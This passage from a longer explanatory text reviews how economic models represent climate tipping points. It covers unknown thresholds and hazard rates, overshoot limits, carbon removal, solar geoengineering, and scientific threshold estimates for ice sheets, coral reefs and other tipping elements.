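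The expert opinions used to set λ fit both approaches, so they don't show which is right. Cai and colleagues interpret them to mean that the chance of tipping by 2100 rises by 12.5 percentage points for each degree of warming after 2000, from 12.5% at 1 °C to 75% at 6 °C. A fixed threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 8 °C above the temperature in 2000 gives exactly these numbers. The hazard formula reproduces them only if λ rises from 0.0027 to 0.0046 over that range. However, the constant increase per degree may partly reflect how Cai and colleagues interpolated.

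This reading puts T̄ at nearly 9 °C above the pre-industrial level, the top of Lemoine and Traeger's range. Warming from 1.5 to 2.0 °C then carries a 7% risk of tipping, and a century at 2 °C adds no further risk. The continuing-hazard formula, based on the same expert opinions, gives a risk of 33% for the warming and the century at 2 °C together, almost five times as high. Cai and colleagues assumed that the experts had steady warming until 2100 in mind. If so, the experts' answers contain no information about the risk after warming stops.

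The two approaches also give the planner different reasons to cut emissions. A continuing hazard is a reason to bring temperature back down, while an unknown threshold is mainly a reason to avoid new records. Suppose that warming is at a record 2 °C and T̄ is 4.27 °C. With an unknown threshold, a further 0.01 °C adds 0.44 percentage points to the risk of tipping. If the world has already been warmer and has since cooled, the same 0.01 °C adds nothing. With the continuing hazard, an extra 0.01 °C that lasts for a century adds 0.25 percentage points, whether or not it sets a record.

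Lemoine and Traeger show how this can lead to a plateau in warming. In a version of their model where temperature responds to carbon at once, the planner holds warming constant for most of the following century. One more ton of emissions would raise the temperature to a level the world has not yet experienced, which is too risky. But cutting emissions further would not make tipping less likely, so the planner waits until the cuts are cheap enough to be worthwhile for other reasons.

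The plateau disappears when the model again includes the delay between carbon and warming. Temperature then peaks only after the carbon stock has begun to fall, and holding temperature at its peak would usually require emissions to rise again. Stabilising the carbon stock also doesn't end the risk, because delayed warming can still push temperature past the threshold.

Both kinds of uncertainty probably exist. Lontzek and colleagues point out that scientists know the thresholds only imperfectly, and that natural variability could make the timing of tipping uncertain even if they knew a threshold precisely. Lemoine and Traeger exclude yearly fluctuations from the temperature that triggers tipping. Cai and colleagues prefer a hazard rate because a fixed threshold would cause tipping even if temperature crossed it only briefly.

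Holding the average temperature constant is not completely safe, because yearly fluctuations can still cross a fixed threshold. Suppose that yearly temperatures vary around 2 °C with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, and that a single year above the threshold is enough to cause tipping. Over a century, the chance of tipping would be 90% for a threshold at 2.2 °C, 13% for one at 2.3 °C and 0.3% for one at 2.4 °C. The risk therefore comes from a narrow range of possible thresholds, and it falls as years without tipping rule them out.

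In DSICE it doesn't fade, because the planner takes λ as known and so learns nothing from years without tipping. A planner unsure about λ would learn, but slowly. If rates of 0.0025 and 0.0045 start out equally likely, a century at 2 °C without tipping raises the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 55%.

### Earlier models and PAGE's discontinuity

Economists have modelled unknown thresholds and hazard rates for decades. In 1976, Cropper modelled a sudden fall in consumption when pollution passes an unknown level. In Heal's 1984 model, crossing the threshold could change how the system behaves afterwards. In 1994, Clarke and Reed used a hazard rate that rises with the stock of pollution. Muttoni (2023), in *How to prepare for and adapt to a climate tipping point*, sorts this literature by whether the uncertainty comes from not knowing the threshold, as in Cropper's model, or from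 randomness in nature, as in Clarke and Reed's. The idea that levels already reached without tipping are safe also predates Lemoine and Traeger, who credit it to a 1996 paper by Tsur and Zemel. Wiskich (2019) traces this literature back to Cropper and adopts Lemoine and Traeger's assumption that each further rise in temperature is equally likely to trigger tipping.

PAGE, an integrated assessment model by Chris Hope at Cambridge, included uncertain tipping before DSICE did. An earlier version, PAGE2002, supplied the estimates for the Stern Review, the British government's 2007 report on the economics of climate change. PAGE calls tipping a "discontinuity", meaning a single, permanent event such as the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. The event becomes possible above a start temperature, and its probability rises with each further degree. Hope (2011), in *The Social Cost of CO2 from the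 PAGE09 Model*, gives these values for the 2009 version:

| Parameter | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming at which the event becomes possible | 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C |
| Added probability for each further degree | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss of GDP in the European Union | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Time scale over which the loss develops | 20 years | 50 years | 200 years |

PAGE draws each parameter from a triangular distribution between its lowest and highest values and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. With the most likely values, the probability of a discontinuity is 20% if warming reaches 4 °C and 40% if it reaches 5 °C. Hope says the ranges are wide because knowledge is so limited. At about 6 °C, the chance of a discontinuity ranges from 20%, with the lowest probabilities and highest threshold, to 100%, with the highest probabilities and lowest threshold. In PAGE2002,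 the whole loss arrived as soon as the event began. In *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model*, Hope (2011) spread the loss over time, which he considered more realistic.

These probabilities depend on the temperature reached, not on the years spent there, so PAGE is closer to an unknown-threshold model than to a continuing-hazard model. Its most likely values correspond to a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 3 and 8 °C. The main difference from an unknown-threshold model is that PAGE compares policies the user specifies in advance, so it has no planner to learn from survival and change course.

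The start temperature largely determines in which scenarios the discontinuity matters. Without new climate policy, mean warming in PAGE09 is just under 4 °C in 2100 and just under 6 °C in 2200. At those temperatures, the most likely parameter values give probabilities of nearly 20% and nearly 60%. In the low-emissions scenario, mean warming peaks at about 2.2 °C, so a discontinuity can occur only in runs that combine, or nearly combine, unusually strong warming with a low start temperature. At exactly 2 °C the probability is zero in every run, compared with 30% per century in DSICE.

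### Tipping that is slow to show itself

People can infer that the temperatures already reached are safe only if they can tell whether the world has tipped. Lemoine and Traeger's planner can always tell, because crossing the threshold changes the climate system immediately. Real tipping elements may take much longer to change. Cai and colleagues list transition times from a 2008 study by Lenton and co-authors: about 10 years for Arctic summer sea ice, 50 years for the Amazon forest, 100 years for the AMOC and more than 300 years for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. An ice sheet could pass its threshold at 1.8 °C and look much the same when the world reached 2 °C. A planner who used Lemoine and Traeger's rule would then wrongly count all warming below 2 °C as safe.

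The size of the error depends on how long the first clear sign of tipping takes to appear. In the example with T̄ at 3 °C, warming from 1.5 to 2.0 °C has a 33% chance of crossing the threshold. Suppose that the world warms quickly to 2 °C and stays there, and that any sign of tipping arrives at random after a certain average delay. The table shows the probability that the world has already crossed the threshold, given that no sign has appeared.

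| Average delay before a clear sign | After 20 quiet years | After 100 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6% | almost 0 |
| 50 years | 25% | 6% |
| 300 years | 32% | 26% |

Two decades without tipping are good evidence that the threshold has not been crossed if the delay between crossing and tipping is 10 years, but almost no evidence if it is 300 years. With the longer delay, even a century without tipping lowers the probability that the threshold has been crossed only from 33% to 26%.

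A 2014 study by Joughin and co-authors, cited by Cai and colleagues, argued that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already collapsing. If so, its threshold lies below the highest temperature reached so far, a range that has zero probability in Lemoine and Traeger's prior. A planner who starts from that prior can never discover the mistake by updating it, because evidence cannot raise a probability of zero. Extending the prior below the highest temperature reached would fix this, but the planner would then have to track thresholds that the world may already have crossed.

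DSICE avoids part of the difficulty, because its planner never treats a temperature as safe just because the world has survived it. Damage also builds up gradually after tipping begins. But as soon as tipping starts, the planner knows it has started and learns the eventual damage, which Cai and colleagues call "a stark simplification". *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) uses a later model with three tipping points to estimate the benefit of detecting when the world has triggered each one. Early detection could be especially valuable for a slow-tipping element if prompt cooling can still save it.

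## What happens in a model after the threshold is crossed

Detecting that the world has tipped is useful only if people can still limit the harm. Whether they can depends on the consequence the modeller attaches to tipping. Six are common, and they enter a model like DICE at different places.

| Consequence | What changes in the model | What later policy can do |
|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of welfare | A fixed amount comes off the planner's total welfare | Nothing |
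| Lasting loss of output | The damage equation multiplies output by 1 − J | Reduce ordinary climate damage, but not J |
| Higher climate sensitivity | In the temperature equation, the same forcing causes more warming | Cut emissions faster |
| Weaker carbon sinks | In the carbon equation, carbon leaves the air more slowly | Cut emissions, though the stock may rise for a while anyway |
| Pulse of released carbon | The carbon equation gains an inflow that people did not emit | Offset the pulse with deeper cuts or carbon removal |
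| Rising seas | A new equation tracks ice or sea level, and the damage function gains a term for it | Slow the melting by cooling, if the model allows it |

The simplest way to model the effect of crossing a threshold is as a fixed loss of welfare. Lemoine and Traeger note that earlier models of climate catastrophe set this loss in advance, so it did not depend on how people responded. If crossing the threshold instead changes the model's climate equations, the harm depends on how much carbon is in the air at the time and on what people do next.

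In the DICE-2023 equations, with carbon dioxide as the only source of forcing, an atmospheric stock of 1,000 billion tons of carbon eventually causes 2.3 °C of warming. If tipping raises climate sensitivity from 3 to 5 °C, the same stock causes 3.8 °C. A pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon that stayed in the air would add 0.25 °C within twenty years and 0.4 °C eventually. Sea level changes much more slowly. If the Greenland ice sheet melted completely, it would raise the seas by about seven metres. At the possible rate of 0.5 to 1 metre per century cited by Cai and colleagues, this would take 700 to 1,400 years.

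### A loss of output that builds up in stages

In DSICE, J is zero until tipping begins and can only rise afterwards. When tipping begins, the planner learns which of three final losses will occur. In the benchmark version, these average 5% of output, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The loss builds up over five stages, and each of the four moves between stages takes a random amount of time, averaging 12.5 years. The chance that the full loss has arrived is 14% after 25 years, 57% after 50 years and 96% after a century.

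The prospect of this loss raises the SCC in 2005 from $10 to $52 per ton of carbon dioxide. Much of this fivefold increase, which Cai and colleagues present as the effect of tipping, comes from a change in the planner's preferences. The $10 figure uses the preferences in Nordhaus's DICE, while the $52 figure assumes a planner who is more averse to risk and more willing to shift consumption over time. That greater willingness to shift consumption alone raises the SCC to $26 without any tipping, so tipping roughly doubles it. If the planner is only as willing to shift consumption as in DICE, tipping raises the SCC from $10 to between $13 and $15, depending on risk aversion.

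The speed of the loss matters almost as much as its size. Without tipping, the SCC is $26. With a low hazard rate and a final loss known to be 10%, it rises to $99 if the loss takes five years on average to develop and to $53 if it takes 200, so the slower loss adds less than half as much.

Lontzek and colleagues used a simpler version in which the loss grows linearly over a fixed period of 5 to 500 years. In their main case, the loss reaches 10% of output after 50 years, and the 2005 carbon tax rises from $10 to $15. Doubling the final loss roughly doubles the extra tax. The extra tax delays the expected date of tipping from 2214 to 2234. They argue that models in which the whole loss arrives at once exaggerate the carbon price, because a slower loss justifies a smaller tax.

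### Stronger warming and weaker sinks

Lemoine and Traeger let tipping change the climate part of DICE. In one set of runs, it raises climate sensitivity from 3 °C to 4, 5 or 6 °C. This represents methane escaping from permafrost and the seabed, or the loss of land ice that reflects sunlight. The usual 3 °C comes from climate models that hold most of this methane and ice fixed. In the other set, tipping cuts the transfer of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75%, as might happen if warming made oceans, soils and forests absorb less carbon.

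The planner faces one kind of tipping at a time and knows what its effects would be, but not the temperature that triggers it. The results below come from paths on which tipping never occurs, so the lower peaks are entirely due to the planner's response to the risk.

| Possible tipping | Peak warming | Peak carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 °C | 637 ppm |
| Sensitivity rises to 4 °C | 3.0 °C | 592 ppm |
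| Sensitivity rises to 6 °C | 2.8 °C | 560 ppm |
| Sinks weaken by 25% | 3.2 °C | 617 ppm |
| Sinks weaken by 75% | 3.0 °C | 588 ppm |

Strong feedback tipping lowers peak warming more than strong sink tipping does, even though sink tipping raises the optimal tax slightly more at first. The optimal tax in 2015 is about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide without tipping, $13.50 with the strongest feedback version and $14 with the strongest sink version. Relative to the tax without tipping, the increase from sink tipping is largest shortly after 2050, and the increase from feedback tipping is largest shortly after 2100.

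The timing differs because the two kinds of tipping leave the planner with different options. If sensitivity jumps while there is still little carbon in the air, rapid emission cuts can keep the stock low and limit the extra warming, but once the stock is high, even very rapid cuts cannot bring it down quickly. Feedback tipping therefore becomes more damaging as carbon builds up, and the extra tax grows with it.

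Weaker sinks are costly even when the carbon stock is low. Before tipping, land and ocean take up about 2.3% of the carbon in the air each year, while other carbon flows back. A 75% cut reduces this uptake to about 0.6%, but the return flow doesn't immediately shrink to match. For a time, land and ocean can release more carbon than they absorb, regardless of human emissions, which is the closest these runs come to a carbon pulse.

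Lemoine and Traeger describe their tipping points as extreme cases, because the climate changes severely and at once. Lontzek and colleagues call an instant shift in climate sensitivity or carbon sinks "scientifically questionable". A gradual shift would give the planner more time to respond, so these tax increases may be too high for slower tipping elements. But the difference between the two kinds of tipping would probably remain, because it comes from how much the planner can do after the shift.

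### Why the tax can fall once the world has tipped

In DSICE, the optimal carbon tax drops sharply at the moment of tipping, although most of the damage is still to come. The planner's problem from the hazard-rate models shows why. Before tipping, the planner emits up to the point where the benefit of one more ton equals its expected cost:

benefit of one more ton = β · [(1 − h) · D₀ + h · D₁ + h′ · (V₀ − V₁)]

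D₀ is the future welfare lost from that ton if the world does not tip in the next period, and D₁ is the loss if it does. The ton also raises the hazard rate by h′, and tipping would lower welfare by V₀ − V₁. The last term is therefore the benefit of making immediate tipping less likely. D₀ includes a similar benefit, because a ton emitted today also affects the chance of tipping in later periods. In Lemoine and Traeger's runs, this effect on later tipping accounts for most of the extra tax.

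After tipping, only β · D₁ remains. In DSICE, emissions no longer affect J, so one more ton causes only ordinary climate damage. That damage is slightly smaller than before, because it is a share of output and output has fallen. Cai explains that the SCC falls immediately because the incentive to prevent or delay tipping has gone. Judging from the figures above, tipping at the start would cut the SCC roughly in half, from $52 to around $26.

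The social cost of carbon (SCC) drops after tipping only if no further tipping is left to prevent, and emissions still cause harm after the drop. Cai notes that the SCC can instead jump up when one tipping event makes others more likely.

Higher climate sensitivity works differently because it makes D₁ larger than D₀. Each ton now causes more warming, which is a new reason to cut emissions. In an example from Lemoine and Traeger where the threshold is crossed in 2075, the planner cuts emissions much more steeply, and carbon dioxide then follows a lower path than it would have without tipping. With weakened sinks, the tax responds less, carbon dioxide ends up much higher and temperature peaks higher.

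In *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering*, Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh (2015) extend DICE and find that the carbon price is lower after tipping, even when tipping raises climate sensitivity. Their result differs from the 2075 example because their planner knows about the risk from the start. The planner in the 2075 example knew nothing about the threshold beforehand, so the tax included no reward for avoiding it. After sensitivity rises, Heutel and colleagues' planner cuts emissions more than in a world without tipping points, but less than in a world that is still at risk.

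### Greenland as a process

All these models treat tipping as an event that happens at a particular moment. A process model instead tracks the ice itself, with no single moment of tipping. The rate of melting depends on the temperature and how much ice is left.

Suppose that in a process model, an ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by seven metres, and its melting adds 0.25 metres per century for each degree of warming above 1.5 °C. A century at 3.5 °C would then raise sea level by half a metre and melt about 7% of the ice. If the world cooled to 1.5 °C, the melting would stop. In an event model with the same threshold, the world would be committed to all seven metres as soon as it passed 1.5 °C. Damage is therefore lower in the process model when the world warms and then cools, and the damage from a single ton of carbon is small and gradual.

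Nordhaus (2019), in *Economics of the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet*, added the melting of the ice sheet to DICE. The melting is slow, partly reversible and driven by warming, with no random trigger. The risk of losing the ice sheet added less than 5% to the social cost of carbon under a range of discount rates and assumptions about the ice.

Discounting explains much of this. At 5% a year, a dollar of damage 135 years from now is worth about 0.14 cents today, and most of Greenland's contribution to sea level would come much later than that. Nordhaus's result also doesn't depend entirely on replacing the tipping event with a process. Damage is very slow both in his model and in a 2016 version of DSICE in which Greenland tips at random, and Cai points out that their results agree if Greenland's tipping doesn't affect other elements.

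Neither approach suits every ice sheet. In the example, the ice stops melting as soon as temperature returns to 1.5 °C, but a real ice sheet whose surface has sunk into warmer air may keep melting. A process model can include this by making the melt rate rise as the ice gets thinner. The point of no return is then a certain amount of remaining ice, and the ice shrinks to that amount only after enough time above the critical temperature.

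### How long a slow element can survive above its threshold

The simple ice-sheet equation from the start, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows why a slow element can survive a brief overshoot. When the push h is just above its critical value of about 0.385, x changes very slowly near the place where the intact state used to be. The ice takes about 24 units of time to get through this slow stretch if the push exceeds the critical value by 0.01, and about 12 if it exceeds it by 0.04, so quadrupling the excess halves the time available. If the push falls back below the critical value soon enough, the ice recovers.

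Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, applied this idea to four tipping elements. In their rule, an element escapes tipping if

χ < 16 · τ² / t²

Here t is the time that warming spends above the threshold. The size of the overshoot, χ, is the peak excess over the threshold divided by how far below the threshold the temperature finally settles. The element's timescale, τ, is how long it takes to recover from a small disturbance at that final temperature. The rule assumes that warming rises and falls in the shape of a parabola.

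Suppose the threshold is 2 °C and the world settles at 1.5 °C. The rule then gives these limits on the time above 2 °C:

| Peak warming | Element that recovers in 10 years | Element that recovers in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 °C | 57 years | 570 years |
| 2.5 °C | 40 years | 400 years |
| 3 °C | 28 years | 280 years |
| 4 °C | 20 years | 200 years |

The time spent above the threshold matters more than the peak excess. Doubling the peak excess shortens the time that can safely be spent above the threshold by about 30%, but if that time is doubled, the peak excess must be a quarter as large.

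Ritchie and colleagues set the threshold in their AMOC model at 4 °C. Warming that peaked 1 °C above the threshold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C caused the flow to collapse from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second. Warming that peaked 2 °C above the threshold but settled in 1,150 years severely weakened the flow, but it recovered. Their model ice cap, which has a threshold of 2 °C, survives a peak of 3 °C if the temperature settles at 1.5 °C within 400 years.

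In the same study, the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest can stay above their thresholds without tipping for a much shorter time, only decades or even a few years. Two warming paths show that the outcome depends on both how fast an element responds and how high its threshold is. When warming peaks at 3.5 °C and takes 350 years to settle at 1.5 °C, the model loses the ice cap, but the forest survives because warming never reaches its threshold. When warming peaks at 5 °C but settles in 120 years, the forest dies and the ice cap survives.

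Ritchie and colleagues chose thresholds from the middle of published ranges, used very simple models and left out natural variability, which could push an element past its threshold early, so these limits are not forecasts. The final temperature also matters, because returning to 1.5 °C helps only the elements whose thresholds lie above 1.5 °C.

Estimates of tipping risk are less reassuring when they allow for uncertain thresholds and timescales. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller et al., 2024) uses a stylised model of four connected elements: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon. If current policies continue through this century, the risk of tipping by 2300 is 45%, with a range of 23 to 71%, even if temperature later returns below 1.5 °C. The risk rises with every 0.1 °C of overshoot, and rises faster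 when peak warming exceeds 2 °C. A temporary overshoot that is safe for one slow element can therefore still be dangerous for the climate system as a whole.

### What immediate and final crossing leaves out

Lemoine and Traeger assume that tipping is immediate and irreversible. This is a reasonable approximation for an element that responds within a few years, but for an ice sheet, which responds much more slowly, it exaggerates the danger of a short temperature peak above the threshold.

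DSICE accounts for how long warming lasts, but differently from the overshoot rule. In DSICE, 50 years at 1 °C above the temperature at which tipping risk begins are as risky as 100 years at 0.5 °C above it. The overshoot rule squares the duration, so for an element whose threshold is at that temperature, the longer, lower overshoot counts twice as much toward the limit. DSICE also assigns some risk to every year of a short overshoot, whereas the rule treats the overshoot as safe until it reaches the limit.

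Some models treat tipping as immediate and final once the threshold is crossed, so later cooling can reduce ordinary climate damage but cannot stop the element from tipping. If a slow element, such as an ice sheet, has not yet passed its point of no return, each decade of earlier cooling may still prevent it from tipping. These models leave out that benefit, so they undervalue bringing temperatures back below the threshold quickly for ice sheets and similar elements.

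### Carbon removal as a way back

Removing carbon from the air can lower temperature faster than emission cuts alone, but it has to start early enough to limit the peak. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (Mendez and Farazmand, 2020) studies this in a very simple climate model with a single threshold. In that model, the cooler climate state disappears above about 478 ppm of carbon dioxide, and temperature rises abruptly by about 6 °C.

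Their carbon equation adds emissions and subtracts the carbon dioxide that natural and artificial sinks remove. The concentration starts at 410 ppm, with emissions adding 5.6 ppm a year and sinks removing 3.1 ppm. Both flows are proportional to the concentration. Halving the emission rate is just enough to make the concentration fall in the long run, but it may first rise past the threshold.

Without the random fluctuations, the equation gives a carbon dioxide peak of about 470 ppm if the emission rate starts falling at once and halves over 50 years. If the halving takes 60 years, the peak is above 480 ppm. Carbon dioxide eventually falls in both cases, but only the faster halving keeps it below the threshold. The halving can take up to about 56 years without crossing the threshold, or nearly 100 years if the sinks are a fifth stronger.

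Mendez and Farazmand look for paths that never exceed the threshold, so they do not assume that a path can exceed it safely for a time. Their 6 °C jump comes from a highly simplified model of the planet. More generally, a policy can meet its long-run carbon target and still cause tipping on the way there.

### Solar geoengineering as insurance or as a remedy

Solar geoengineering cools the planet by reflecting sunlight, without removing any carbon, so it works faster than emission cuts. In the simple theoretical model that Heutel and colleagues use to explain their results, reflecting sunlight affects temperature in the next period, while emission cuts take two periods.

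In their numerical version of DICE, crossing the threshold can raise climate sensitivity from 3 to 5 °C (feedback tipping), weaken carbon sinks by half (sink tipping), or cause a direct economic loss equivalent to a 10% increase in climate damages. The threshold lies at an unknown temperature, as in Lemoine and Traeger's model. Geoengineering has side effects of uncertain size, which are assumed in the central case to cost 3% of output if it cancels all human-caused forcing. A fifth of ordinary climate damage comes directly from carbon in the air and ocean, so cooling cannot remove it.

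Heutel and colleagues compare three rules for geoengineering: a ban, an insurance rule that allows it at any time, and a remediation rule that allows it only after the tipping point is crossed.

| Rule | Effect on emission cuts and the carbon price | Effect on temperature and carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The threat of tipping generally leads to more cuts, and the carbon price is about twice as high as under the other rules | Highest temperature, lowest carbon stock |
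| Insurance | The threat of tipping barely changes cuts or the carbon price | Lowest temperature, highest carbon stock |
| Remediation | The price stays high until tipping and then falls | Temperature between the others, with the widest range of outcomes |

Under the insurance rule, geoengineering handles almost all of the tipping risk. Substantial emission cuts are still optimal, but the amount of carbon in the air grows throughout the 200-year simulation, whereas under the ban it eventually falls. If the geoengineering stopped, the temperature would rise towards the level set by the carbon in the air, possibly well past the threshold.

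In this model, geoengineering works less well when it starts after tipping than when it starts early, because cooling cannot undo the crossing. It reduces only the damage that still depends on temperature. If tipping causes a direct economic loss, cooling can do little afterwards, and the optimal use of both geoengineering and emission cuts falls sharply.

That result depends on treating the crossing as final. If an ice sheet has passed its critical temperature but still has most of its ice, cooling within the safe period could prevent tipping altogether, and the remediation rule would be worth more than Heutel and colleagues find. For the Amazon, the safe period might end before there was any agreement to start cooling. Their model also rules out negative emissions, so it cannot be used to test whether geoengineering could hold temperature down for a few decades while carbon removal reduced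 the stock of atmospheric carbon.

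## Which tipping elements are plausible, and at what warming

How long the world can safely overshoot a threshold depends on the threshold's location, which economic models mostly assume. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, the planner's expected threshold is 2.5 °C. In PAGE, the most likely temperature at which a discontinuity becomes possible is 3 °C, and Ritchie and colleagues put the AMOC's threshold at 4 °C. Climate scientists estimate a separate threshold for each tipping element, with wide ranges.

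Two assessments collect most of these estimates. Armstrong McKay and co-authors (2022) reviewed the literature in *Science* and listed nine elements whose tipping would affect the climate globally and seven with mainly regional effects. *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025) updated the evidence. Its science section, *Earth System tipping points and risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025), gives most of the threshold ranges below. The other ranges and most of the central estimates and times come from the 2022 review.

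| Element | Threshold (range) | Time the change takes | Main consequence | Confidence that it can tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C (1.0–1.5) | About 10 years | Loss of reefs that feed and protect coastal communities | High |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C (0.8–3.4) | 1,000–10,000 years | About 7 m of sea-level rise | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C (1.0–3.0) | 500–13,000 years | 3–5 m of sea-level rise | High |
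| Permafrost on land, abrupt thaw | 1.5 °C (1.0–2.4) | 100–300 years | Extra carbon dioxide and methane | Medium for regions |
| Subpolar gyre convection | 1.8 °C (1.1–3.8) | 5–50 years | Cooling around the North Atlantic | Medium |
| West African monsoon | 2.8 °C (2.0–3.5) | 10–500 years | Wetter, greener Sahel | Low |
| East Antarctic marine basins | 3.0 °C (2.0–6.0) | 500–10,000 years | Several metres of sea-level rise | High |
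| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (1.5–6.0) | 50–200 years | Up to 0.2 °C of extra warming, less regional rain | High locally, medium for regions, low for the whole forest |
| AMOC | 4.0 °C (1.4–8.0) | 15–300 years | Severe winters in north-west Europe, shifted tropical rains | Medium |
| Rest of the East Antarctic ice sheet | 7.5 °C (6.0–10.0) | At least 10,000 years | About 34 m of sea-level rise | Medium |

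The last column shows only how strong the evidence is that an element can tip under plausible future conditions within the coming centuries to millennia, not how likely it is to tip or how precisely its threshold is known. For example, scientists have high confidence that the Greenland ice sheet can tip, but its possible thresholds span 2.6 °C.

Estimates of some thresholds have changed since 2022. The central estimate for corals fell from 1.5 to 1.2 °C, and the bottom of the Amazon's range fell from 2.0 to 1.5 °C. The top of Greenland's range rose from 3.0 to 3.4 °C. The 2022 review included a sudden collapse of northern permafrost at about 4 °C and an abrupt loss of Barents Sea ice at 1.6 °C. Abrams and colleagues now judge that permafrost has no global tipping point (medium confidence) and that Barents Sea ice has none either (low confidence).

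### How scientists estimate a threshold

Past warm periods show how much ice survived at a given temperature. Greenland's ice sheet partly collapsed between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the world may have been up to 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. It may have collapsed more fully about 400,000 years ago, when warming perhaps reached 2 °C and sea level was probably 6 to 13 metres higher than today. But the Earth's orbit was different then, so sunlight fell differently across the seasons and latitudes. The warm period 400,000 years ago also lasted longer, which Abrams and colleagues consider the likely reason for its greater ice loss. Such records show what thousands of years of warmth can do, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a temperature peak that lasts a century.

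Modellers can also hold the temperature at successive levels and wait for a simulated ice sheet to stop changing. Petrini and co-authors did this for Greenland in 2024 and found nearly complete melting at 3.2 to 3.4 °C, which is why the top of the range rose. Results from such experiments depend on what the model includes. Current Antarctic models, for example, don't resolve the narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the continent's extreme snowfall and contributed to the collapse of two ice shelves.

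Researchers can also search existing simulations for sudden jumps. Terpstra and co-authors (2025) did this for 57 models in which carbon dioxide rises steadily. Convection in the subpolar gyre weakened abruptly in 24 of them, at 0.5 to 2.9 °C of warming, with a median of about 1.5 °C. A jump doesn't prove tipping, because it may follow the warming without any feedback that would keep it going. The method can also overestimate the threshold for a slow element, because the world continues to warm between the crossing and the visible jump.

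Observed decline is the most direct evidence of tipping, but it is also the hardest to separate from natural variation. Antarctic sea ice grew slowly until 2014, then shrank by far more than its usual variation. Some researchers see a lasting shift, but Abrams and colleagues still consider it uncertain whether the sea ice can tip. Conversely, an ice sheet may look almost intact for decades after crossing its threshold.

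Experts use their judgement to combine the results of these methods into a single range. Abrams and colleagues assign high confidence only when several independent kinds of evidence agree. But experts read the same papers and may share blind spots. The ends of their ranges don't correspond to fixed percentiles, so a modeller who wants a probability distribution has to choose its shape.

### Ice sheets: high confidence, uncertain thresholds

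Greenland's main feedback is that melting lowers the surface into warmer air. Much of West Antarctica is instead vulnerable because its ice rests on ground far below sea level, and in places that ground slopes down towards the interior. If warm seawater pushes back the line where the ice begins to float, the ice at that line becomes thicker. Thicker ice flows faster into the ocean, which pushes the line back further. The retreat continues until it reaches higher ground.

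Researchers disagree about whether West Antarctica's collapse has already begun. Abrams and colleagues cite modelling by Bett and co-authors (2024) in which part of the Amundsen Sea coast may have passed a tipping point, and a study by Hill and co-authors (2023) that found it had not. Other simulations suggest that today's temperatures already commit West Antarctica to a long-term collapse. Abrams and colleagues therefore no longer consider 1 °C, the bottom of the range, a safe limit, and suggest 0.5 °C as a precaution. A planner whose prior for the threshold starts at today's temperature would rule out both values.

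A second proposed feedback has lost some support. When a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can leave a cliff of ice too tall to support its own weight, and the collapse of one cliff may expose another. Nobody has observed this chain reaction in Antarctica. In 2024, Morlighem and co-authors used three ice-sheet models and found that West Antarctica may be less vulnerable to it than scientists had thought. Ice-core evidence also suggests that the Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last warm period, when the region was hotter than today. These findings weaken the case for a very fast collapse more than the case for a low threshold, because the ice can retreat over sloping ground without cliffs collapsing.

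The Wilkes, Aurora and Recovery marine basins of East Antarctica share West Antarctica's shape but probably tip later. Blasco and co-authors (2024) ran an ice-sheet model with simulated climates from about three million years ago. West Antarctica collapsed with only 0.5 to 1 °C of ocean warming, and the Wilkes basin retreated at around 3 °C. These are ocean temperatures, so they don't translate directly into global warming. In another ice-sheet model, by Coulon and co-authors (2024), surface melting led to the complete loss of West Antarctica and a retreat of the East Antarctic basins only after 7.5 °C of warming. The gap between these results is one reason to treat the ranges as rough.

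### Are coral reefs already tipping?

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live inside them. In a long marine heatwave, the corals bleach: they expel the algae and turn white. Most can recover if the next heatwave doesn't come too soon. If too many die, seaweed can take over the reef and stop the corals from returning even after the water cools.

The fourth global bleaching event on record began in 2023. By April 2025, 83.7% of the world's corals had experienced heat strong enough to cause bleaching, compared with 65.7% in the event of 2014 to 2017. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* concludes that reefs are already reaching their tipping point. It notes that warming of about 1.35 °C has passed the central estimate for that point, 1.2 °C, and that 2024 alone was warmer than the upper limit of 1.5 °C.

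They also consider it virtually certain (a probability above 99%) that reefs will tip if warming settles at 1.5 °C. The probability is this high because the assumed range of thresholds ends at 1.5 °C, so every threshold drawn from it lies at or below that temperature. The figure is therefore only as reliable as the upper end of the range.

Some evidence suggests that the upper end could be too low. Klein and co-authors (2024) reviewed methods for projecting coral loss and found that researchers disproportionately cited those that predict the largest losses, which are generally simple models of excess heat. In laboratory tests by Jury and Toonen (2024), several Indo-Pacific species had enough inherited variation to adapt to roughly the warming that the Paris Agreement allows. But Abrams and colleagues argue against raising the threshold because real reefs also face overfishing, pollution and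 more acidic water. Heat exposure also doesn't always kill coral, and the final mortality figures for the latest event were not available when Abrams and colleagues wrote.

### Permafrost and the Amazon: more than a temperature

Permafrost on land holds more than 1,000 billion tons of carbon in its top three metres. As it thaws, microbes turn some of this carbon into carbon dioxide and methane. Most thaw is gradual, but ice-rich ground can quickly slump or turn into a lake, exposing deeper carbon. These sudden local collapses could increase permafrost emissions by 40% in a high-emissions future, and current Earth system models leave them out. Because the collapses happen at different times in different places, global permafrost emissions still rise fairly smoothly with temperature.

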